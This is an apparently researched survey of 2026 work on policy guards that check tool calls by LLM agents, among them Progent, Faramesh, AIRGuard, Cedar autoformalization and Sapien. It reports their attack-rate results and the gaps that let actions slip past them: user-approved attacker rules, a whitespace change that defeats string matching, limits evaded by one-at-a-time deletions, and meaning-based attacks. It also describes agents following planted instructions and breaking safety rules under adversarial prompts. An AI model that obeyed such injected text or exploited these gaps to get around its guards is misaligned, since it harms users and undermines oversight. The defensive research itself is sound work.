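Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. But the guarantee does not cover changes that the user approves, and someone who accepts nearly every prompt, as most Claude Code users do, would probably accept the attacker's rule too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not cover the agent's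 written answers and depends on correct and complete policies.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) focuses on reducing equivalent calls to one record. In one example, three versions of the same email call differ in field order, and one also has an extra empty field and a trailing space in the message. Faramesh reduces all three to the same text and computes one hash from it. It then permits, defers or denies the action, and a tool runs only if it receives a signed permit for that hash.

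Someone has to decide which differences are harmless. A trailing space hardly matters in an email, but on Linux it can distinguish two files. Faramesh also runs identical requests only once, which prevents accidental repeats. If the shop wants to refund a customer the same amount twice, the records need a field that tells the two refunds apart.

Fatmi ran the tests on a single computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, all 10,000 trials of one action gave the same hash, and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. The tests don't show how often the verdicts are right, and Fatmi treats checking whether an action matches the user's intent as out of scope.

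*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds fields that the call itself lacks. It records the capability an action uses, its target, its expected effect and the source that most directly led the agent to propose it. It separately records who granted the agent authority, for which targets and for how long. A web page can supply information but never authority. For example, a document that describes an outside address as an "audit" service doesn't authorise the agent to send reports there.

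| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap: successful attacks, no guard | 20.9% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 63.7% |
| AgentTrap: successful attacks, AIRGuard | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed, no guard | 94% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed, AIRGuard | 76% | 72% | 75% | 78% |

AgentTrap tests attacks hidden in add-on skills and helper files, and DTAP-150 covers work in fields such as finance and law. AIRGuard lowered the share of work the agents completed by 11 to 18 percentage points on DTAP-150 and by at most 4 points on AgentTrap.

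AIRGuard has to infer the expected effect and the source, so its records can be wrong even when every call is well formed. With the two GPT models, 17 attacks in AgentTrap succeeded despite the guard, and in 11 of them AIRGuard failed to recognise the risk of the decisive action.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate an agent's instructions and written policies into rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. A checker then rejects rules that contradict one another or don't fit the schema, which declares the type of every field. For agents that work with medical records, one rule forbids requests for more than 50 records by testing `context.input._count > 50`. Because `_count` is a number, the rule doesn't depend on how the agent writes the number.

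Mondl and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-record tasks. The rules blocked all 99 runs in which an agent under adversarial prompts tried to write to a record, but they also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that included a write. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation, which the recorded agents had probably not done. A live agent might have asked for confirmation after the rules first blocked it. The test measured how much of the written policy the rules enforce and did not measure how useful an agent remains under them.

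### A string inside a typed call

For many of its rules, the same Cedar schema passes a tool's arguments as one field, `arguments: String`. Cedar checks that this field is a string, but not the types of the arguments inside it. A rule meant to stop searches without a patient uses pattern matching, looking in the string for the text `"patient_id":null`. A space after the colon would prevent the match without changing the meaning of the JSON, so the rule works only if the software always writes JSON in the same way.

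A tool such as `run_query(query: String)` or `run_command(command: String)` has the same problem, because any text has the correct type, including a query that empties a table. A Progent rule can test the string with a regular expression, but this brings back the errors of text rules. The guard can instead parse the string and make a typed action from the result.

A guard may have to parse a single tool call more than once. In `psql -c "DELETE FROM sessions"`, the shell starts PostgreSQL's command-line client and passes it a query. The guard needs a shell parser to find the argument, a description of the client's options to recognise the argument as a query, and a SQL parser to find the deletion. If any of these is missing, the guard should record the target as unknown.

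Turning nested data into simple fields can also lose information. A medical entry can carry several codes for the same thing, but Cedar rules cannot pick out one item from a set, so the software Mondl and colleagues use copies only the first code into the typed record. According to comments in their schema, a rule could miss an entry that lists its codes in a different order.

### Narrow tools and general ones

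Developers can avoid nested payloads by giving the agent narrower tools. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares `send_money(recipient, amount)`, whose arguments show its effect, with `run_python(source)`, which would require a guard to analyse a whole program. The shop could offer `delete_expired_sessions(environment)`, which accepts only "live" or "staging". The developer writes the SQL condition once, so the agent can't confuse `AND` with `OR`.

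Narrow tools seem to help even without a guard. According to Mondl and colleagues, in an earlier experiment by Hong and others on MedAgentBench, agents that sent raw HTTP requests broke a safety rule in 39% of ordinary runs. Replacing each kind of request with a typed tool lowered the rate to 23%, and from 78% to 62% under adversarial prompts. Agents can thus still misuse a well-typed tool. Hand-written checks then removed all violations of the 23 rules they covered, out of 88 in the written policy.

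Typed actions make an agent less flexible. If a customer asks the shop to delete one account's sessions, `delete_expired_sessions` can't do it. The developer has to write another tool, or the agent has to ask for a more general one. In one test, Tiffany and colleagues removed the Python tool from all agents, including those without a guard, which affected a handful of tasks. Because every agent lost the tool, the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction limited them.

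A narrow tool also doesn't restrict an agent that can do the same thing through a shell, as the agent at PocketOS could. A reasonable compromise for the shop is to give the agent a general query tool that uses a read-only account, plus a narrow tool for each common kind of change.

Even with narrow tools, a guard that can only switch each tool on or off must often either block a needed action or allow a risky one. In one test, an agent had to work through a to-do list that arrived by email, and one item required a reply. The guard withheld `send_email` because it could leak data, so the agent couldn't reply. Sapien allowed the tool only for emails to the list's sender, which let the agent reply.

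### When each action is allowed and the series is not

The deletion rule allows `delete_file` for any expired session, one file at a time. Suppose a fault in the export writes the wrong year into every file, so all 40,000 sessions appear to have expired. A single action to delete them all would exceed the limit of 2,000, and the guard would refer it to a person. But an agent that deletes the files one by one would never exceed the limit, because each action has a count of 1.

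To enforce a limit on a series of actions, the guard needs a record of earlier ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may transfer only a limited amount to any recipient in one day. If the limit is 500, the guard should allow two transfers of 200 to the same recipient but stop a third. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, adds the proposed amount and compares the result with the limit. The same method works for the shop if the guard counts deletions by day. The guard should take the date from a clock that the agent can't change.

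Ray also discusses a rule that the assistant must not send anything after the user has revoked its access. To enforce this rule, the guard only has to record that access was revoked.

This approach can't enforce some policies on sequences of actions. Ray proves that a guard that decides before each action, without altering any sequence that complies, can enforce only policies whose violations occur at a definite point. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" has no such point, because the confirmation could still come later. If the guard allows a payment, it can't undo it when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it also prevents sequences in which a confirmation would have followed. A program could enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, or a developer could change the policy to "no second payment until the first is confirmed",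 which the guard could enforce.

The proof assumes that the guard's information about each action is correct. The guard can add up amounts exactly, but it needs a fallible judge to decide whether an email contains personal data.

Counters can also make a policy hard to analyse in advance. When policies can use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it is trivial. Ray shows that the question is decidable for limits whose counters only rise and for revocation. Neither result prevents a guard from enforcing these policies while the agent runs.

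Sapien lets a policy describe an entire series of tool calls. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have changed. The notation is a regular expression in which the symbols are tool calls instead of characters. The shop could use it like this:

```
list_expired()@old . delete_file(path=PREDICATE(was_listed))*

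def was_listed(path):
    return path in old.result
```

The agent must first call `list_expired`, and Sapien stores the result as `old`. The dot means "followed by", and the asterisk permits any number of deletions. Each deletion must name a file from the stored list. A rule on single calls can't express this restriction, because nobody knows the file names when the policy is written.

Sapien turns the expression into a finite automaton and keeps the stored values for each possible position in it. One call can fit the policy in two ways. For example, if an agent has to forward an invoice and answer a question, its first email search could belong to either task. Sapien keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

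If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if no series of calls allowed by the policy could achieve the attacker's goal. Their results therefore cannot be compared with the attack rates for Progent and AIRGuard, which come from actual runs.

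| | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out, four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon: attacks ruled out, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks use tools that the task itself needs, so a list of permitted tools stops few of these attacks. With Sapien, the agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. On Toolathlon, Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to write a policy, and the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

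More than four in five of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message. A policy can require the agent to read `notes.md` and then send one email to Alice, but judging whether the email is a faithful summary takes a language model. Sapien also follows the request as written, so if the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy will permit that deletion.
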